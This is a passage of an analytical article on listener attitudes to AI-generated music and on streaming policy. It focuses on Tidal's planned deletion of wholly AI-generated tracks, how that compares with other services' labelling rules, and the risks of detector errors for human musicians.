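These experiments suggest how AI-generated songs can end up in the playlists of people who dislike AI music. If they don't know who or what made a song, they judge it by its sound, and if they like it, they are likely to assume a human made it.

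### What people say they want

In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The 2025 figure was also 80%, but Deezer reported it only for fully AI-generated music. The table compares other answers from the two years.

| Answer | Who answered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music | Streaming users | 73% | 72% |
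| Would filter out fully AI-generated music | Streaming users | 45% | 41% |
| Would skip it without listening | Streaming users | 40% | 43% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity | Streaming users | 66% | 61% |
| Expect AI to bring more low-quality, generic music | Everyone | 51% | 54% |
| Think AI could reduce creativity in music production | Everyone | 64% | 67% |
| Think it threatens artists' livelihoods | Everyone | 70% | 69% |
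| Have used AI at least a few times | Everyone | 72% | 84% |

More people used AI in 2026, but fewer were curious about AI-generated music. The rise in AI use was by far the largest change in the table, while most opinions about music moved by five points or less. Attitudes became somewhat more negative, though most people were already sceptical in 2025.

The fall in demand for a filter doesn't fit this trend. People may have become more used to AI-generated songs, or they may prefer to skip the occasional one themselves. Oddly, 61% said they would listen once out of curiosity and 43% said they would skip without listening, so at least 4% must have said both. Such answers show roughly how people feel, but they are a poor predictor of what people will do when a particular song comes on.

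Support for labels is easier to express than a wish to avoid AI music, because a label takes nothing away from anyone. The order of the questions may also have increased support for labels. In 2025, respondents took the listening test first, and 71% were surprised by the results and 52% were uncomfortable. They then answered questions about labels, presumably knowing that they had failed the test.

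People are more tolerant of artists using AI as a tool than of AI making most of a track. In 2026, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with AI and little human involvement. Schwarzkopp reports that 57% of Germans objected to a favourite artist using someone else's voice. Germans most often wanted labels to show how the artist had used AI, which a plain "AI" tag doesn't do.

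Across all countries, 60% didn't want fully AI-generated tracks in the major charts alongside human-made ones. The German answers suggest that not all of them wanted a ban, since 33% of German respondents rejected any place in the charts and another 27% favoured separate charts for AI music.

Research that Deezer wasn't involved in also found growing dislike. Michigan Public reports that in Luminate's surveys, interest in AI music fell between May and November as some people turned from positive to negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent. An agree-or-disagree question about labels doesn't measure that indifference well, since someone who hardly cares can still agree.

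### Differences between countries

Opinion changed most in the United States. The share of Americans who see AI as a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. The share who expect it to play a significant part in music creation fell by 11 points, to 51%. The share who expect a loss of creativity rose by four points, to 69%.

If Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 Americans each year, the first two changes are too large to be chance, but the four-point rise is borderline. The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool has fallen from well above the eight-country figure of 35% to just over it, so Americans haven't become unusually hostile.

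Brazilians are much more positive, with 61% calling AI a valuable tool. They also report the most exposure to AI-generated music, and the share who believe they have heard a fully AI-generated track rose by 17 points in a year. Exposure and approval may go together because people who like AI music look for it, or because hearing it makes it less alarming.

In France, 88% of respondents want labels on fully AI-generated music and 90% want them on AI-assisted music, the highest figures in the survey. The French are also the most worried about creativity, at 76%, up six points. Deezer is a French company and has labelled AI-generated albums since June 2025, so the French have had more reason than most to think about labels.

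Japanese respondents report the least contact with fully AI-generated music, though the share who say they have never listened to it fell by six points. People can only report songs they recognised as AI-generated or learned about afterwards. A Japanese and a Brazilian listener could have heard the same number of these songs and still answer differently if Brazilians talk about them more or suspect them more readily.

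### Stated wishes and saved songs

Most people's scepticism about AI music doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that 57% of Deezer's newcomers had saved some. If the figures described the same people, the 41% who would filter out AI music and the 57% who have some would add up to 98%, so the two groups need not overlap.

Some people who dislike AI music have almost certainly saved it by accident. But most streaming users didn't ask for a filter, and some don't care where a song comes from. One participant in the experiment by Stammer and colleagues wrote, "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated." People can also want AI-generated songs labeled and still save them, just as they can want ingredients listed on food and still buy it.

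Other people may object to AI music until they hear it. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe report in *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (University of Dayton, 2026) that 88% of consumers say they prefer human-made music. But after less than a minute of listening, people rated an AI-generated song as highly as the same song labelled "human-made". In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's study, even participants who strongly opposed AI in music preferred the AI-generated piece two thirds of the time, though many of them didn't know AI had generated it.

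A better test of what people want would be whether they keep a saved song after learning that it is AI-generated. New Deezer users can see its AI labels on the albums they import, so the company could count how many delete the labelled tracks within a month. If most do, they probably didn't know the tracks were AI-generated when they saved them. If most keep them, they either don't mind or haven't noticed the labels.

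The Dayton researchers' results suggest that labels would discourage some people, but not most. Even listeners who enjoyed an AI-generated song were 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for instance by sharing it. If none of the newcomers knew which songs were AI-generated, and labels would have led them to save 15–25% fewer of those songs, then in the simple calculation 47–51% of them would still have had at least one.

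## How Tidal's ban works, and what other services do instead

From 9 December 2026, Tidal will delete every recording it judges wholly AI-generated and refuse new ones. Most other streaming services keep such tracks but label them, leave them out of recommendations or pay less for them. Hardly anyone plays the tracks that Tidal plans to delete, so even a large number of deletions will have little effect on what people hear. The ban also relies on a detector, which can miss popular AI-generated songs and flag human musicians' work by mistake.

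### The rules Tidal introduced in June

Under its policy of 29 June, Tidal would label wholly AI-generated tracks and withhold their royalties from 15 July. It could also remove any that impersonated artists, misled listeners or had links to fraud. The same rules applied to Tidal Upload, which lets musicians add their own recordings and earn money directly from fans.

The policy's opening sentence, which TechRadar quotes, defines AI music as music that AI has "wholly or substantially" generated. But in *AI Policy*, a help page from the end of June, Tidal limited its action to wholly AI-generated music because detectors weren't reliable enough for anything else. It intends to include "substantially" AI-generated music once detectors improve.

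By August, Tidal had expanded its *AI Policy* page. According to that version, listeners could report unlabelled AI-generated tracks and turn off labelled ones in their settings. Tracks they turned off wouldn't play, and Tidal would remove them from that person's recommendations.

This implies that Tidal was still recommending AI-generated tracks to everyone who hadn't changed the setting. Deezer keeps them out of recommendations for all its users. Tidal seems to have gone from labelling the tracks to deleting them without first trying Deezer's approach.

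### Which recordings Tidal will delete

Tidal judges the recording, not the composition, so it will presumably delete the songs that Telisha Jones releases as Xania Monet. She writes the lyrics, but Suno generates the audio.

A track with even one human-played instrument is not wholly AI-generated. In August, answering a question about tracks that are "99% AI-generated (or less)", Tidal acknowledged that some partly AI-generated music might remain unlabelled. An uploader could try to get around the ban by adding a tambourine to a Suno song, but the detector might still flag the track because most of the sound would carry the generator's traces.

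According to Houghton, Tidal will delete the wholly AI-generated tracks in its catalogue from 9 December and forbid distributors to deliver more. It will also reject any submission whose metadata (the information that accompanies a recording, such as its title and the performers' names) identifies it as made solely with AI tools. Ircam Amplify's detector will check the audio as well.

Ircam Amplify suggests that distributors and record companies use the same detector before they deliver music. This would save Tidal work, but it could also make a mistake more harmful. If a distributor refused a human-made song because the detector wrongly flagged it, the song might not reach any streaming service, including those that allow AI-generated music.

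Reports of the ban don't cover what subscribers will see in their playlists when Tidal deletes a track. When a record company withdraws a song, streaming services usually grey out the title or remove it from the playlist, and Tidal may well do the same. Either way, subscribers lose the song because they have no copy of their own.

If Tidal's subscribers were like the people who joined Deezer in October, more than half would lose at least one saved track. In the simple calculation, nearly two thirds of those who lost any would lose exactly one. Some might not notice, and others might notice without learning that the song was AI-generated.

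The ban could also lower Deezer's next count. If Tidal removes the songs from playlists, people who later move from Tidal to Deezer will have fewer AI-generated tracks to import. Tidal is probably too small for this to make much difference.

### Why reports give both 27 and 29 million

Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, reported that Tidal would delete roughly 27 million tracks, which is how many already had Tidal's AI label. Houghton's headline gives 29 million, which is an estimate by Tidal's Robert Andersen of how many the company will have deleted when it finishes. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, points out that none of the reports explains the difference.

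New deliveries probably account for most of the gap. Andersen expects Tidal to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day under the ban. At that rate, about 1.2 million more would arrive in the 15 days between the announcement and 9 December, bringing the total to just over 28 million. If Tidal had counted the 27 million in mid-November, new deliveries would explain the whole gap. Tidal may also expect to find older AI-generated tracks that it hasn't labelled yet.

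Andersen's daily estimate is consistent with Tidal's other figures. If 80,000 to 85,000 tracks are 43% of deliveries, the average share over 90 days, Tidal receives about 190,000 tracks a day, about 110,000 of them human-made. Deezer's daily numbers are similar.

If the number of human-made tracks was the same as usual on 6 November, that day's peak of over 60% would mean at least 165,000 AI-generated tracks, twice the daily average. A single distributor clearing a backlog could cause such a peak, so it's a poor guide to what Tidal would normally receive.

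### Tidal's reasons for the ban

Tidal argues that AI-generated tracks bury the music its subscribers are looking for. In a statement quoted in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026), the company concedes that "not all songs catch on immediately" and that artists need time to find fans. Plenty of human-made songs also have no listeners, and Tidal doesn't want to delete those. It considers AI-generated music different because there is so much of it.

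Although 96% of AI-labelled tracks had no plays in three months, Tidal didn't publish the same figure for human-made tracks, so we can't tell how much less popular the AI-generated ones are. Much of the AI-generated music is also new and has had less time to find listeners.

Some accounts of the ban misstate the figure. Andersen wrote that 96% of AI-generated songs "receive zero plays at all", which leaves out the three-month limit. Houghton describes the tracks as noise "that 96% of listeners ignore", but the figure is a percentage of tracks, not listeners.

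If people don't play these tracks, the tracks can bury human-made music only by taking up space in search results, lists of new releases and recommendations. Tidal has given no figures on how often that happens. It could easily hurt a musician with a common name or song title, but probably not a well-known singer.

Tidal also says AI-generated music that misleads listeners or impersonates artists diverts royalties. But Tidal had already stopped paying for wholly AI-generated tracks in July, so deleting the labelled ones won't save it any royalties. Unlabelled AI-generated tracks can still earn money, and Tidal has to detect them before it can delete them.

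The June rules already covered impersonation. Tidal removed about 65,000 suspected impersonations, roughly one for every 400 tracks with its AI label. There may be many more it hasn't caught, but impersonation alone is a weak reason to delete everything else.

Boles and Houghton mention the cost of keeping music that almost nobody plays. A three-minute lossless song takes up about 25 megabytes, so 27 million would need roughly 675 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about $13,500 a month. Backups, several versions of each file and processing would multiply the cost, but it would still be small for a company that could pay nearly $300 million for Tidal.

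Tidal's ban seems more likely to be meant to set it apart from its rivals than to save storage, since it removes very little that subscribers listen to. Boles notes that the decision would be much harder for a service where AI-generated tracks had a large audience.

### Whether Tidal was the first

Andersen called Tidal the first major streaming service to ban AI-generated music. Bandcamp announced a ban in January 2026, but Landymore doesn't count it as a proper streaming service because it is mainly an online shop where people buy recordings from artists and labels.

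Qobuz is a French subscription service known, like Tidal, for high audio quality. In February it published a charter that declares a "zero-tolerance policy" towards AI-generated content but allows AI as an aid in mixing, mastering and composing, according to the post *French music streaming service Qobuz bans AI generated music*. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) also reported in June that Qobuz prohibited fully AI-generated content.

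It is less clear that Qobuz deletes the tracks. The Fader writes that Qobuz's detector labels them in both new releases and the existing catalogue, which would be unnecessary if Qobuz removed them all. Giella says Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations.

Tidal can therefore claim to be the first major service to announce the deletion of all its AI-generated music, if "major" excludes Bandcamp and Qobuz. But it wasn't the first music service to prohibit it.

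### What other services do with the same track

A journalist for Music Business Worldwide heard a song in a British clothes shop and looked up the artist, Sunlashed. Deezer had labelled the music as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not. A listener's chance of finding out that a song is AI-generated therefore depends heavily on which app they use.

The table compares the rules that would apply to a fully AI-generated track.

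| Service | What the rule covers | What happens to the track |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal, from 9 December | Wholly AI-generated recordings | Tidal deletes or rejects it |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or substantially by AI | Bandcamp prohibits it |
| Qobuz | Fully AI-generated content | Qobuz prohibits it on paper, but may only label it |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated recordings | It gets a label and no recommendations, and earns nothing from fraudulent plays |
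| Spotify | AI artists whom listeners could mistake for people, and spam | The artist's profile gets a badge, and spam loses its recommendations or its place in the catalogue |
| Apple Music | Recordings, compositions, artwork and videos with a material AI contribution | The supplier must tag it, and Apple plans to show a label |
| YouTube | AI use in any upload | The uploader must disclose it, and AI music earns less |

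**Bandcamp**'s rule is broader than Tidal's. It prohibits music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", as well as using AI to imitate other artists or styles, Ars Technica reports. A Suno song with one human-played instrument would probably still break this rule. But "substantial" is open to interpretation, so a musician who sings over an AI-generated backing track can't be sure whether the song is allowed.

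Bandcamp relies on users to report suspected AI music, according to *AI-Generated Music* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. Users who report a recording may know the artist or have noticed an implausible number of albums, but they are also likely to make mistakes, because listeners do badly at identifying AI music in experiments. Bandcamp sells individual recordings rather than paying artists from a shared royalty pool, so an AI-generated album that nobody buys doesn't reduce what other artists earn.

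**Deezer** spent two and a half years developing its detector before the first labels appeared in June 2025, according to its head of research, Manuel Moussallam (GBH, 2025). People can still play and save labelled songs, and will still find them in searches unless they turn on the planned filter.

Deezer plans to delete tracks that go unplayed for several months, which could eventually remove most of its AI-generated music if such music attracts as few listeners there as it does on Tidal. The main remaining difference would be that Tidal also deletes the small minority of AI-generated songs that people play, while Deezer keeps them.

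**Spotify** mostly acts against deception and spam. Its AI Persona badge marks the profiles of invented performers, not individual recordings. Boles reports that Spotify also gives artists a tool to block AI uploads under their names. But it has also made deals that will let subscribers create AI remixes.

In October, Spotify announced that it had taken more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations, though Landymore notes that it didn't delete them. Giella reports that Spotify also removed another 75 million AI tracks from the service, and that it announced this in October as well.

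The 75 million figure seems to be older and less specific. SoundGuys describes it as the number of spam tracks Spotify removed in a year, and mentions it alongside the impersonation and spam rules Spotify introduced in September 2025. Adding the two numbers to get 125 million AI tracks would therefore be a mistake.

**Apple Music** relies mainly on the companies that supply its music to declare AI use. In March it introduced optional tags for this. On 20 August it told suppliers that they must tag anything in which AI created "a material portion", as Alston (2026) reports in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. Listeners will see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Apple also has a tool to check the tags, according to Belfiore (2026) in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés*.

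Apple's rule covers far more music than Tidal's, but it has milder consequences. A band whose AI-generated backing vocals make up a material part of a song would have to declare them, but the song would stay on the service. The "Made With AI" label could confuse listeners because it can refer to a recording, a composition, a video or a cover image.

**YouTube** requires uploaders to disclose AI use. On 7 December, Houghton reported that YouTube was also cutting royalties for AI music and adding a detector for cloned voices. Lower royalties make mass uploads less profitable, but people can still hear and save the songs. According to Giella, **Amazon Music** acts against deception, spam and impersonation but has no other explicit rules on AI music.

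In July, eight music industry organisations, including the international record industry's trade body IFPI and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, agreed on the labels "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", according to Mixdown's *Music industry agrees on labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks* (2026). The labels are voluntary. They would help honest musicians describe what they did, but someone passing off a Suno song as human-made has no reason to use them.

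### The leaked study of missing labels

The leaked study that The Guardian covered on 7 December came from one of Universal, Sony or Warner. In *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, Lee (2026) reports that even well-known AI artists lacked AI labels on the five services studied, including Tidal.

Record companies compete with AI-generated music for listeners and royalties, so the company that ran the study had an interest in showing that streaming services do too little. But The Guardian also sent the services specific unlabelled tracks and artist pages, and their replies largely confirm the problem.

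YouTube updated the tracks. Apple asked the record companies and distributors concerned to review theirs and add the tags. Even after a newspaper pointed out the tracks, Apple relied on these suppliers to confirm that AI was involved.

Spotify replied that it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Yet some of the artists The Guardian had pointed out presented themselves as human musicians and still had no badge when the article appeared. Deezer, which the study rated the most consistent, blamed tools that remove traces of AI.

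Tidal didn't reply. Its case matters most for judging the ban, because it had been labelling AI-generated music since July and will use the same kind of detection to decide what to delete. If Tidal can't identify a well-known AI singer with millions of plays, her songs may stay on the service while it removes millions of tracks that nobody has heard.

Such songs would barely change Tidal's 96%, because even 1,000 popular tracks without a label are very few compared with 27 million. But they could account for a large part of what people play and save, so the number of deleted tracks is a poor measure of the ban's effect on listeners. Tidal could instead report what share of plays went to the tracks it deleted.

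### Human musicians who lose their recordings

If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, a service with 100 million such tracks would mistakenly remove 10,000 of them by deleting everything flagged. Deezer states this rate as the upper limit for its own detector, and it doesn't apply to Tidal's.

Ircam Amplify claims to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 5,000 human-made tracks (0.02%). If the 27 million tracks labelled as AI are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, the catalogue has about 430 million tracks, and about 400 million of them have no AI label. At that error rate, Tidal would wrongly delete up to about 80,000 human-made tracks.

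Wrongful deletions would make up only about 1 in 340 of all deletions, so more than 99% of deletions could be correct and the ban could still remove the work of thousands of musicians. The true number may be far lower, since Ircam Amplify gives 0.02% as an upper limit and nobody has yet documented a wrongful deletion under the ban. But the company sells the detector, and Boles notes that nobody has audited the figure.

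New releases add to the risk. Only human-made tracks can be falsely flagged, and about 110,000 of them arrive each day. At the error rate Boles uses, up to 22 of these would be wrongly rejected daily, or some 8,000 a year. Boles instead applies the rate to the 80,000 or more AI-generated tracks that arrive each day.

A wrong deletion is worse for a musician than a wrong label. Under the June rules, a musician who was wrongly labeled lost royalties and credibility, but people could still play the song. After a deletion, the song also disappears from search results and perhaps from playlists. Tidal could restore it later, but by then a new release might have missed the weeks when most people would have discovered it.

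Musicians could appeal against an AI label before the ban. In June, Tidal told them to contact its support team and said it might consider information about how they had made the music. By August, Tidal had a form with the option "This track was wrongly tagged as AI". Boles found no appeals process in the reports of the ban and argues that Tidal should publish one before the deletions begin. Tidal could presumably use the existing form, but musicians would also need to know how long a review takes and whether a restored track returns to people's playlists.

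In its August instructions, Tidal invited appeals from people who "did not use AI to create the recording". That leaves out a band that played most of a song and generated one instrument with AI. Tidal permits such recordings, so the band would have good grounds to appeal if the detector flagged its song, but the wording might discourage it from doing so.

Reviewers can't settle most appeals by listening, since people do little better than chance at recognising AI-generated songs. They would need other evidence, such as separate recordings of each instrument or early versions of the song, which a musician working on a computer may have kept. Someone who recorded an album in 1994 and has since lost the tapes probably couldn't provide these, but an original CD would prove that the album predates AI music generators.

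Tidal could avoid many errors by using release dates in the same way. If a recording came out before music generators existed, a flag on it must be wrong. To confirm the date, Tidal could check whether the recording was already in its catalogue years ago, since an uploader can enter a false date in the metadata.

Tidal could also require two detectors to agree before it deletes a track. If the second wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, both would wrongly flag only eight of 400 million tracks. In practice, the number would be higher, because detectors look for similar traces and would make some of the same mistakes. Tidal would also delete fewer AI-generated tracks, because each detector misses some that the other finds.

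### Enforcement and honest disclosure

Tidal's ban puts honest distributors at a disadvantage. Tidal rejects a track if its distributor declares it wholly AI-generated, but the track may get through if the distributor declares nothing. Apple's rule creates less of this problem because a truthfully tagged track is labeled and remains available.

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that streaming services are "very permissive" and still depend too much on uploaders declaring AI use. Tidal's detector is meant to catch undeclared tracks, and Tidal now forbids distributors from delivering them. But the three rules Houghton lists include no penalty for distributors that break them. Fining distributors for each undeclared track, or threatening to stop accepting their music, would give them a stronger reason to check what they deliver.

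A song with AI-generated vocals and human-played guitars might need Apple's tag, while Tidal would accept it. Distributors that send every service the same yes-or-no answer about AI would therefore label some songs incorrectly. The industry's separate tags for AI-generated and AI-assisted music would help.

Tidal appears not to have found all the AI-generated music in its catalogue. By August, Deezer had detected about 15 million more AI-generated tracks than Tidal had labelled by November. That difference is too large to ignore, but it isn't a count of what Tidal missed, because Deezer's total includes tracks it may since have deleted and the two catalogues aren't identical.

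Both services report similar numbers of new AI-generated tracks each day, so the gap is probably in older tracks or tracks from less common generators. Uploaders who want to stay on Tidal could switch to a generator that Ircam Amplify's detector often misses, or use the tools that remove AI traces.

Boles suggests watching whether the 43% share of AI-generated deliveries falls after 9 December, as a sign that the filter is working. The share could also fall because uploaders have become better at hiding AI music. Tidal could check which explanation is right by investigating a random sample of the tracks it accepts, for example by asking the musicians for their recording files.

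Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the former head of the trade body UK Music, rejects the argument that AI music is too difficult to police. Njoku-Goodwin cited Deezer's measures against royalties for AI music, YouTube's tools against fakes and Tidal's ban as evidence that services can act. Their detectors catch a lot of AI music, and a filter that stops most mass uploads is useful even if some tracks get through. Popular AI singers are harder to police because their uploaders have more to gain from evading detection.

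### Listeners who want to keep the songs

Some people knowingly enjoy AI-generated songs and don't want a streaming service to remove them. Before the ban, Tidal let people who disliked AI music turn it off in their settings while others kept listening, but the ban removes that choice.

However, the setting worked only for people who knew about it and only on tracks labelled as AI-generated, and musicians' songs still competed with AI-generated ones in everyone else's search results. Tidal could have hidden AI-generated tracks by default and let listeners turn them back on. That would have reduced the clutter for most people without deleting anyone's favourite song or a wrongly flagged album.

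Some polling supports Tidal's ban. Luminate measured a fall in interest in AI music in 2025, with the balance of positive and negative views dropping from −13% to −20%, according to Michigan Public. But people who dislike AI music in general may not want a service to delete a song they have saved. In Deezer's survey, only 41% of streaming users said they would even filter out fully AI-generated music.

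Tidal's subscribers can still find most of the deleted songs on other services. If Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube introduced the same ban, as Andersen has urged, people who like AI-generated music would have few places left to hear it. If all the services wrongly flagged a human musician's song, it would lose almost its entire streaming audience, and the musician would have to appeal to each service separately.
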